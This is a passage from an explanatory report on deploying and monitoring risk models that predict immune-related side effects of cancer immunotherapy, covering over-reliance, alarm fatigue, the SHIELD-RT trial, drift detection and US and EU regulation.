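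Calibration is more sensitive to the change, but no easier to interpret. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would show that patients with a predicted survival of 40% had an actual survival of 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, it has not improved their choices. Either the doctors treated patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. A clinic that succeeds in preventing irAEs should therefore expect fewer of them than the model predicts, but it would see the same gap if staff had stopped recording them.

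The clinic can separate these explanations only by comparing its patients with similar patients whose doctors did not have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend deciding at random which doctors receive it.

### Using the score only to add care

A clinic can avoid most of these dangers by using a high score only to add care and never to weaken the cancer treatment. It then matters much less whether high-scoring patients are also the ones who benefit most from the treatment, and the clinic doesn't need to know how each patient would do on a weaker regimen.

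Added care can still indirectly cause patients to miss treatment. Closer checks will find more mild irAEs, some of which would have settled unnoticed, and the ASCO guideline advises doctors to consider pausing immunotherapy at grade 2. A flagged patient could then miss doses or receive steroids for a problem that would have gone unnoticed in an unflagged patient. Doctors should therefore apply the same rules for pausing the drug to everyone, whatever their score. The clinic should also compare missed doses in flagged and unflagged patients, because a difference would show that the score was affecting treatment.

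### Patients with a low predicted risk

Every model misses some cases. The table gives three examples of how many a model would miss among 1,000 patients. The first row uses the example from the opening section, the second uses CIPHER (assuming 5% of patients develop pneumonitis), and the third uses the lowest-risk tier of the elastic net heart model.

| Model | Cases | Cases it misses | Patients with a low score | Risk in that group |
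|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe irAE, invented model | 100 | 40 | 796 | 5.0% |
| Pneumonitis, CIPHER | 50 | 10 | 802 | 1.2% |
| Heart inflammation, elastic net | 20 | 8 | 705 | 1.1% |

Being placed in the heart model's low tier lowers a patient's estimated risk of an event only from 2.0% to 1.1%. A developer could truthfully report that 98.9% of patients in that tier had no event, but the same was true of 98.0% of all patients.

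The missed cases matter most if the clinic makes time for extra calls to high-risk patients by cutting calls to the others. Suppose usual monitoring catches 70% of severe irAEs early in both groups, or 70 of the 100 in the first row. The clinic then moves nurse time to flagged patients, and it catches 85% early in that group but only 40% in the other. That is 51 of 60 in the flagged group and 16 of 40 in the other, or 67 in total, three fewer than before. If it had made the extra calls without cutting monitoring for the low-risk group, it would have caught 79.

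Every patient should therefore still get at least baseline tests, blood tests before each cycle, education about symptoms and a phone number that someone answers. The clinic should use the model only to decide who gets more than that. If the clinic has no extra staff time, it should test any shift in monitoring before adopting it.

A low-risk prediction can falsely reassure patients too, and they may wait a few days before ringing about diarrhoea. A low 90-day score also does not cover month seven, and first irAEs in the study by Kuwabara and colleagues began as late as day 749. It is safer to tell patients that everyone on the drug can have a serious side effect, and that they should ring about any new symptom.

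### Over-reliance and alarm fatigue

Doctors may also rely too heavily on a low score. For example, a doctor might see that a breathless patient has a low predicted risk of pneumonitis, treat them for an infection and send them home. But the score no longer applies once the patient has symptoms. If breathlessness is ten times as common in people with pneumonitis as in other patients, it raises a predicted risk of 1.2% to about 11%, which is enough to justify a scan.

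No published study appears to have measured how much doctors over-rely on irAE risk scores. The nearest evidence is that trial staff labelling notes for Gallifant and colleagues seemed partly to accept whatever the system suggested.

People who accept a program's suggestion about a written note may also accept its risk estimate. A clinic can reduce this danger by removing the estimate from the screen doctors use to assess new symptoms.

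Too many alarms cause the opposite problem, because staff who see mostly false ones stop responding. If 5% of patients develop pneumonitis, four of every five CIPHER flags would be false. A model that recalculates risk during treatment raises many more alarms. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients on treatment, updates their scores every 21 days as Gong and colleagues did, and flags a tenth of the scores. That makes about 350 alarms a year. If 7% are correct, which is about the average for Gong and colleagues' model, about 24 will be real and staff will see about six false alarms a week.

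The clinic can set the cut-off so that the model flags no more patients than the nurses can call, send the alarms to one named nurse instead of every doctor, and avoid repeating an alarm for a patient who is already receiving extra calls. A higher cut-off also misses more cases, which is another reason to keep the minimum monitoring for everyone.

### Exclusion from treatment and trials

Doctors have advised many people with autoimmune disease against immunotherapy, although Le and colleagues found that the cancers of those who were treated responded about as well as other people's. A risk score could extend the same caution to many more people and make it seem precise. Clinics should therefore not rule out treatment because of a score alone. A doctor who advises against the drug should explain its possible benefits as well as its risks.

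Trials could also use the score to exclude patients. In the invented model above, 204 of 1,000 patients have a high score, and 60 of them will have a severe irAE. If a trial excluded all 204, the rate among the other 796 would be 5%, half the 10% rate among all 1,000. Doctors who later gave the drug to everyone would see twice as many severe irAEs as the trial had led them to expect.

Excluding patients also deprives later models of data. Qian and colleagues left people with autoimmune disease out of their group of 870, and the study behind the joint lung cancer model also excluded them, so neither study can show how these patients fare. If trials did the same with high-scoring patients, nobody would learn whether their predicted risks were accurate or how much they would have benefited from treatment. Trials can avoid this by admitting high-scoring patients with closer monitoring, recording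 every participant's score before treatment, and reporting survival and side effects separately for patients with high and low scores.

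## Bringing a model into the clinic and watching it

No irAE prediction model appears to be in routine clinical use, and no published randomised trial appears to have compared care with and without one. A hospital that wants to use a model will therefore have to produce much of the evidence itself. The table lists the steps in a sensible order.

| Step | What the clinic does | What it must show before the next step |
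|---|---|---|
| 1. Past patients | Runs the finished model on its own old records | Predicted risks match observed rates, and the model beats simpler rules at the chosen threshold |
| 2. Silent running | Runs the model on new patients and hides the output | Scores are ready before the first infusion, the number of flags fits the staff time, and the risks are not grossly wrong |
| 3. Limited use | Shows the score to one team, which gives every flagged patient the same response | Staff deliver the response, and flagged patients don't miss more cancer treatment than others |
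| 4. Randomised trial | Compares care with and without the model | Fewer severe irAEs or hospital stays, with no loss of cancer control |
| 5. Routine use | Uses the model for everyone and monitors it | Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use |

### Past patients and silent running

If a hospital starts 400 people a year on checkpoint inhibitors and 10% of them have a severe irAE within six months, it sees 40 events a year. It therefore needs two and a half years of records to reach the 100 events that reviewers recommend for an external test. It should also test a rule that uses only the number of drugs and the type of cancer on the same patients. If the model does no better than that rule, the hospital can stop work on the model.

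In silent running, the model calculates a risk for each new patient as treatment starts, but the patient's care team doesn't see it. This tests the live data, which can differ from old records in ways that earlier tests would not reveal. Gallifant and colleagues, for instance, saw performance fall in the silent test of their note-reading system.

Live data can be harder to work with than the past records used to build a model. SHIELD-RT, a 2019 trial at Duke University, used a model to choose radiotherapy patients for extra visits. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) explains that a simple query had found 8,134 past courses of radiotherapy for building the model, but finding new courses each week took more work. The scheduling system used the label "final treatment" both for the last session of a long course and for a course with only one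 session, so staff had to check these by hand. They also had to read unsigned prescriptions and work out which ones doctors still intended to use. This work took a physics trainee a median of five hours a week.

An irAE model could have the same problem if a doctor has planned a second drug but has not yet signed the order. A team can check for this by rerunning the model a month later, using only data dated before the first infusion. If a patient's score has changed, someone entered or corrected data late, so the test on past patients used information that the live model will not have.

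Silent running finds broken data feeds within weeks, but it takes longer to test whether the predicted risks are accurate. Six months of new patients at the example hospital would include about 20 with a severe irAE, and the last of those events would appear six months after enrolment ended. If the model predicts 20 events, any number from 12 to 28 is consistent with correct predictions. The hospital would easily notice an error as large as the one in the heart models, whose predicted risks were at least twelve times too high, but it could miss an error of a quarter.

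### Limited use with a fixed response

The clinic then shows the score to one team and decides in advance how that team will respond to a high score, such as with a weekly call from a named nurse for 12 weeks. If each doctor responded differently, nobody could tell what the model had changed. A fixed response also stops doctors from informally using a high score as a reason to weaken the cancer treatment.

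This step tests whether the response happens. In SHIELD-RT, staff completed 444 of the 557 extra visits (79.7%). Hong and colleagues report that most of the others were missed because staff missed an alert or patients forgot. The clinic should also compare missed doses, steroid use and extra scans in flagged and unflagged patients. This step cannot yet show that patients benefit, because it has no comparison group.

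### Designing the randomised trial

A trial that tests a model's effect on patients is often called an impact trial. In the simplest design, researchers run the model on everyone and randomly assign only the flagged patients to extra care or usual care. In a broader design, they randomly assign all patients to care with or without the model.

Suppose the model flags 20% of patients, the flagged patients have a 30% risk of a severe irAE, and weekly calls cut that risk to 20%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, the first design needs about 580 flagged patients, found among 2,900 who start treatment. The second needs about 6,400 patients, because the calls lower the rate across the whole group only from 10% to 8%. The example hospital would take seven years to complete even the smaller trial, so several hospitals would have to work together.

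The smaller trial shows only whether extra care helps the patients whom the model flags. To test whether the model chooses patients better than a doctor would, a hospital can randomly assign patients to two groups, with the model choosing who gets extra calls in one group and doctors choosing in the other.

Either design has a weakness if the same doctors treat both groups, because a doctor who learns to watch flagged patients closely may start to watch the others closely too. Assigning whole clinics or doctors at random avoids this but requires more patients, since people treated by the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

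### SHIELD-RT, the nearest evidence

*System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2020) used the first design. Its model, a set of boosted trees (XGBoost), predicted whether a patient would need acute care, meaning an emergency department visit or an unplanned hospital admission, during radiotherapy. The team trained the model on patients treated at Duke from 2013 to 2016 and did not change it during the trial.

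From January to June 2019, the model assessed 963 courses of radiotherapy and flagged the 361 with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The team had chosen that threshold in advance from clinical judgement, the earlier data and the staff available. It randomly assigned 314 of the flagged courses to either the usual weekly visit or two visits a week, and later excluded three ineligible courses. The costs in the table come from *Health Care Cost Reductions with Machine Learning-Directed Evaluations during Radiation Therapy*, by Natesan, Eisenstein and colleagues.

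| | One visit a week | Two visits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Courses of radiotherapy | 157 | 154 |
| Acute care during treatment | 35 (22.3%) | 19 (12.3%) |
| Acute care during treatment or the 15 days after | 51 (32.5%) | 34 (22.1%) |
| Hospital admission during treatment | 24 (15.3%) | 10 (6.5%) |
| Average medical cost per course, adjusted | $3,110 | $1,494 |

About one fewer in every ten flagged courses led to acute care when patients had a second weekly visit. The true reduction could be between 1.6 and 18.3 percentage points. Only 2.7% of the unflagged courses led to acute care, so the model had sorted patients well.

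The extra visits took a median of five minutes each, or roughly 37 hours for all 444. Running the model took about 140 hours over the 22 weeks in which the system worked, with the trainee spending five hours a week and the lead investigator an hour and a half. The system was offline for three other weeks, and nobody assessed the courses that began then. The 140 hours come to less than an hour for each course with extra visits, which is small beside a saving of about $1,600.

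There are several reasons why the result may not carry over to irAEs:

- **The patients were different.** Only 6 of the 311 courses included immunotherapy, and the most common reasons for acute care were neurological problems, poor nutrition and complications of treatment.
- **Extra visits were easy to arrange.** Radiotherapy patients often come to the hospital every weekday, so staff could see them after a treatment session. Someone on a checkpoint inhibitor may come only every few weeks, and would have to make a special trip or take a phone call.
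- **The period at risk was short.** The median course lasted 34 days, while many irAEs begin months after the first dose.
- **Both groups were flagged.** The trial shows that a second visit helps high-risk patients. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model might have done as well, and that extra visits might also help low-risk patients.
- **Patients and staff knew who had extra visits.** This could have affected decisions to go to the emergency department, although Hong and colleagues expected it to raise the number of visits.

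The team also registered the trial only in February 2020, after it had ended, and ran it at a single hospital. *Community-Based Health System Validation of the SHIELD-RT Machine Learning Model*, by Elia, Benson and colleagues, reports a later test of the model on 1,047 past courses in a community health system. The AUC was 0.755, against 0.851 for the trial patients who had usual care. The model missed 42% of the courses that led to acute care (sensitivity 58.0%). The predicted risks were still well calibrated, which makes a local trial reasonable. Nobody has yet shown that extra visits chosen by the model reduce acute care outside Duke.

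### Studies of irAE models so far

The largest relevant study is I-CHECKIT, run by SWOG, a US cancer trials network. It is observational, so it doesn't change anyone's care. Its registry entry, *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Toxicity Risk Prediction in Solid Tumors*, lists a target of 2,062 patients, who fill in questionnaires at the start of treatment and at weeks 4, 12, 24 and 52. They also give a tissue sample and, if they agree, blood. Collecting these data during treatment should give better labels than old records.

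According to SWOG's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Toxicity (I-CHECKIT)*, the study has enrolled 73% of its target. Enrollment has closed for patients taking immunotherapy alone but remains open for those also receiving chemotherapy. People who stopped an earlier checkpoint inhibitor because of an irAE cannot join, so the study will provide little evidence about restarting treatment.

Two other studies are further from model-guided care than they sound. Veeva's *Evaluating Informatics Assisted Immune Related Adverse Event Detection* describes a randomised trial of software that searches health records daily for irAEs that have already begun, to find patients for a store of research samples. Decentrialz's *Digital Remote Monitoring of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy Induced Toxicity* describes a Mayo Clinic study in which 100 patients will report symptoms through a phone app. The description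 mentions no risk model, but clinicians could use an app like this to monitor patients with high risk scores.

*Immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated myocarditis* presents a score that estimates the chance of serious complications in patients who already have myocarditis. Doctors in Paris acted on the score by stopping the checkpoint inhibitor in seven patients who scored 0 and giving them no immune suppression. None died of myocarditis or had a major heart or muscle complication within a month. With only seven patients, the true rate of complications could be as high as 40%, and the score does not predict who will develop myocarditis.

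Developers of the forecasting models are still planning tests on new patients. Vanderbilt Health reports that the Tennessee team hopes to run such tests. Cao and colleagues have produced an online tool and plan a study of new patients at several hospitals.

### Why a working model goes wrong

Drift is a change in patients, treatment or records that makes a model's predictions less accurate over time. Four kinds matter most for irAE models.

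**New drugs and combinations.** A model that takes the number of drugs as an input would treat nivolumab with relatlimab the same as nivolumab with ipilimumab, although their risks may be quite different. Cao and colleagues warn that new drugs and combinations could change the risk factors and the performance of their model.

Doctors increasingly give checkpoint inhibitors before or after surgery to patients with earlier-stage cancer. These patients are less likely to die of cancer within a year than patients with advanced disease, so more of them live long enough to develop a late immune-related side effect. A model built on patients with advanced cancer could therefore underestimate their risk.

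Changes in record-keeping can alter the data a model receives. If a laboratory starts to report troponin in nanograms per litre instead of nanograms per millilitre, the same blood sample gives a number 1,000 times as large. A new template for clinic notes can hide a symptom that the model used to detect.

**Changed testing.** More frequent liver tests find more hepatitis, so the model will seem to predict too little of it.

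### What to track and how many events it takes

Checks on the model's inputs can find a fault within days, while checks on patients' outcomes take months or years. A clinic needs both. A reasonable schedule is:

| What to track | How often | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a score before the first infusion; share with each input missing | Weekly | A broken data feed |
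| Average of each input; share of patients flagged | Monthly | New drugs, patients or laboratory units |
| Share of flagged patients who got the response; missed doses in flagged and unflagged patients | Monthly | Staff are ignoring the score or overreacting to it |
| Observed and expected severe irAEs, by number of drugs and by flag | Every three months, over the past year | Wrong predicted risks |
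| Hand check of a random sample of labels | Every three months | Errors in recording irAEs |
| AUC and calibration slope | Yearly, or after 100 events | Worse ranking or overfitting |

The hand check matters most if software finds the irAEs. In Gallifant and colleagues' silent test, the system matched human reviewers on the cause of an irAE in 87% of notes but was much less reliable on its grade. If such a system starts to record grade 2 events as grade 3, the risk model will appear to underpredict severe irAEs even though the model has not changed.

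The number of events needed to notice a fault depends on its size. If the true risk is r times the predicted risk, the clinic has about an 80% chance of noticing once the number of events that the model predicts reaches

expected events = [1.4 ÷ (√r − 1)]²

The last column applies this to the hospital with 40 events a year.

| True risk compared with predicted risk | Expected events needed | Time to collect them |
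|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 12 | 4 months |
| Half as high | 23 | 7 months |
| One and a half times as high | 39 | 1 year |
| A quarter higher | 141 | 3½ years |

Detecting a change takes longer in practice, because the hospital must wait up to six months to learn each patient's outcome. For myocarditis, at a rate of 1%, a hospital would need about three years to notice even a doubling of the risk. Hospitals that use the same model should therefore pool their counts.

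A fall in the AUC takes even longer to detect, because with 40 events a year, a measured AUC of 0.75 could reflect a true value from about 0.66 to 0.84.

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clinic that checks four times a year could have at least one in nearly one year out of five. After one out-of-range count, staff should inspect the data and read some patient charts. If the next count is also out of range, the clinic should stop using the score until it finds the cause, and recalibrate the model if the predicted risks are wrong. One named person should have the authority to switch the model off. Doing so should be safe, because patients still get the minimum monitoring that everyone on the drug receives.

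### When prevention hides a fault

Successful prevention can make a useful model look less accurate, as happened in SHIELD-RT. The AUC was 0.851 among patients on usual care but 0.820 when the team included those who had extra visits. Predicted risks in the extra-visit group also exceeded the observed rate of acute care, though chance could explain most of the differences. Hong and colleagues could interpret these results because they had randomised some flagged patients to usual care.

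A hospital that uses the model routinely can keep such a group by randomly leaving, say, one in ten flagged patients on usual care. At the example hospital, that would be eight patients a year with two or three events, too few to draw conclusions from. Twenty such hospitals together would have 160 patients and nearly 50 events a year. But withholding the extra care is acceptable only while doctors are unsure that it works. Once a trial has shown a benefit, withholding that care just to monitor a model is hard to defend.

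Unflagged patients are a more practical comparison group, because their care has not changed. The example hospital would expect 16 severe irAEs a year among its 320 unflagged patients, enough to notice a doubling in about nine months. This check can miss a fault that affects only patients with high predicted risks.

Hospitals can also start using the model at different times, so the later ones serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. A large group of hospitals could compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who have nearly the same risk but receive different care. Both methods are weaker than a randomised trial, because hospitals differ and few patients fall close to the threshold.

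### When the model is a medical device

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic device or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about a patient's care.
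- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads CT scans, such as CIPHER, fails the first condition and is therefore a device. Models that use routine records are harder to classify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in its 2022 guidance that software giving a risk score for a specific medical condition did not qualify for the exemption. It issued a more permissive version in January 2026, so a team should check its model against the current text. A random forest may still fail the fourth condition, because a doctor cannot easily trace how it calculated a patient's risk.

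A company usually needs FDA authorisation before it sells a device. Its application can include a plan for future changes, such as recalibration. Without an approved plan, a significant update may need a new review.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for predicting disease. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent body must assess devices in these classes before they are sold. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can avoid that assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its needs.

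The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk and adds duties for them, including managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check which date is in force before planning a launch.

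### Who answers for errors

Responsibility depends on what went wrong. A doctor remains responsible for the treatment decision, and a court would usually ask whether a competent doctor would have done the same. A low risk score would be a poor defence for sending a breathless patient home without a scan. A hospital may be at fault if it skipped local testing or ignored alarms or signs of drift. A developer may be liable for a defect in the model, although US courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product.

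European law is clearer about developers' liability. The 2024 product liability directive expressly includes software, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, so a hospital should get legal advice before it refits a model it has bought. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves claims against doctors and hospitals mainly to national law.

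For each patient, the hospital should store the score, the version of the model, the input values, who saw the result and what they did. Without that record, the hospital could not tell whether a missed case of myocarditis came from a wrong prediction, a missing blood result or an alert that nobody read.
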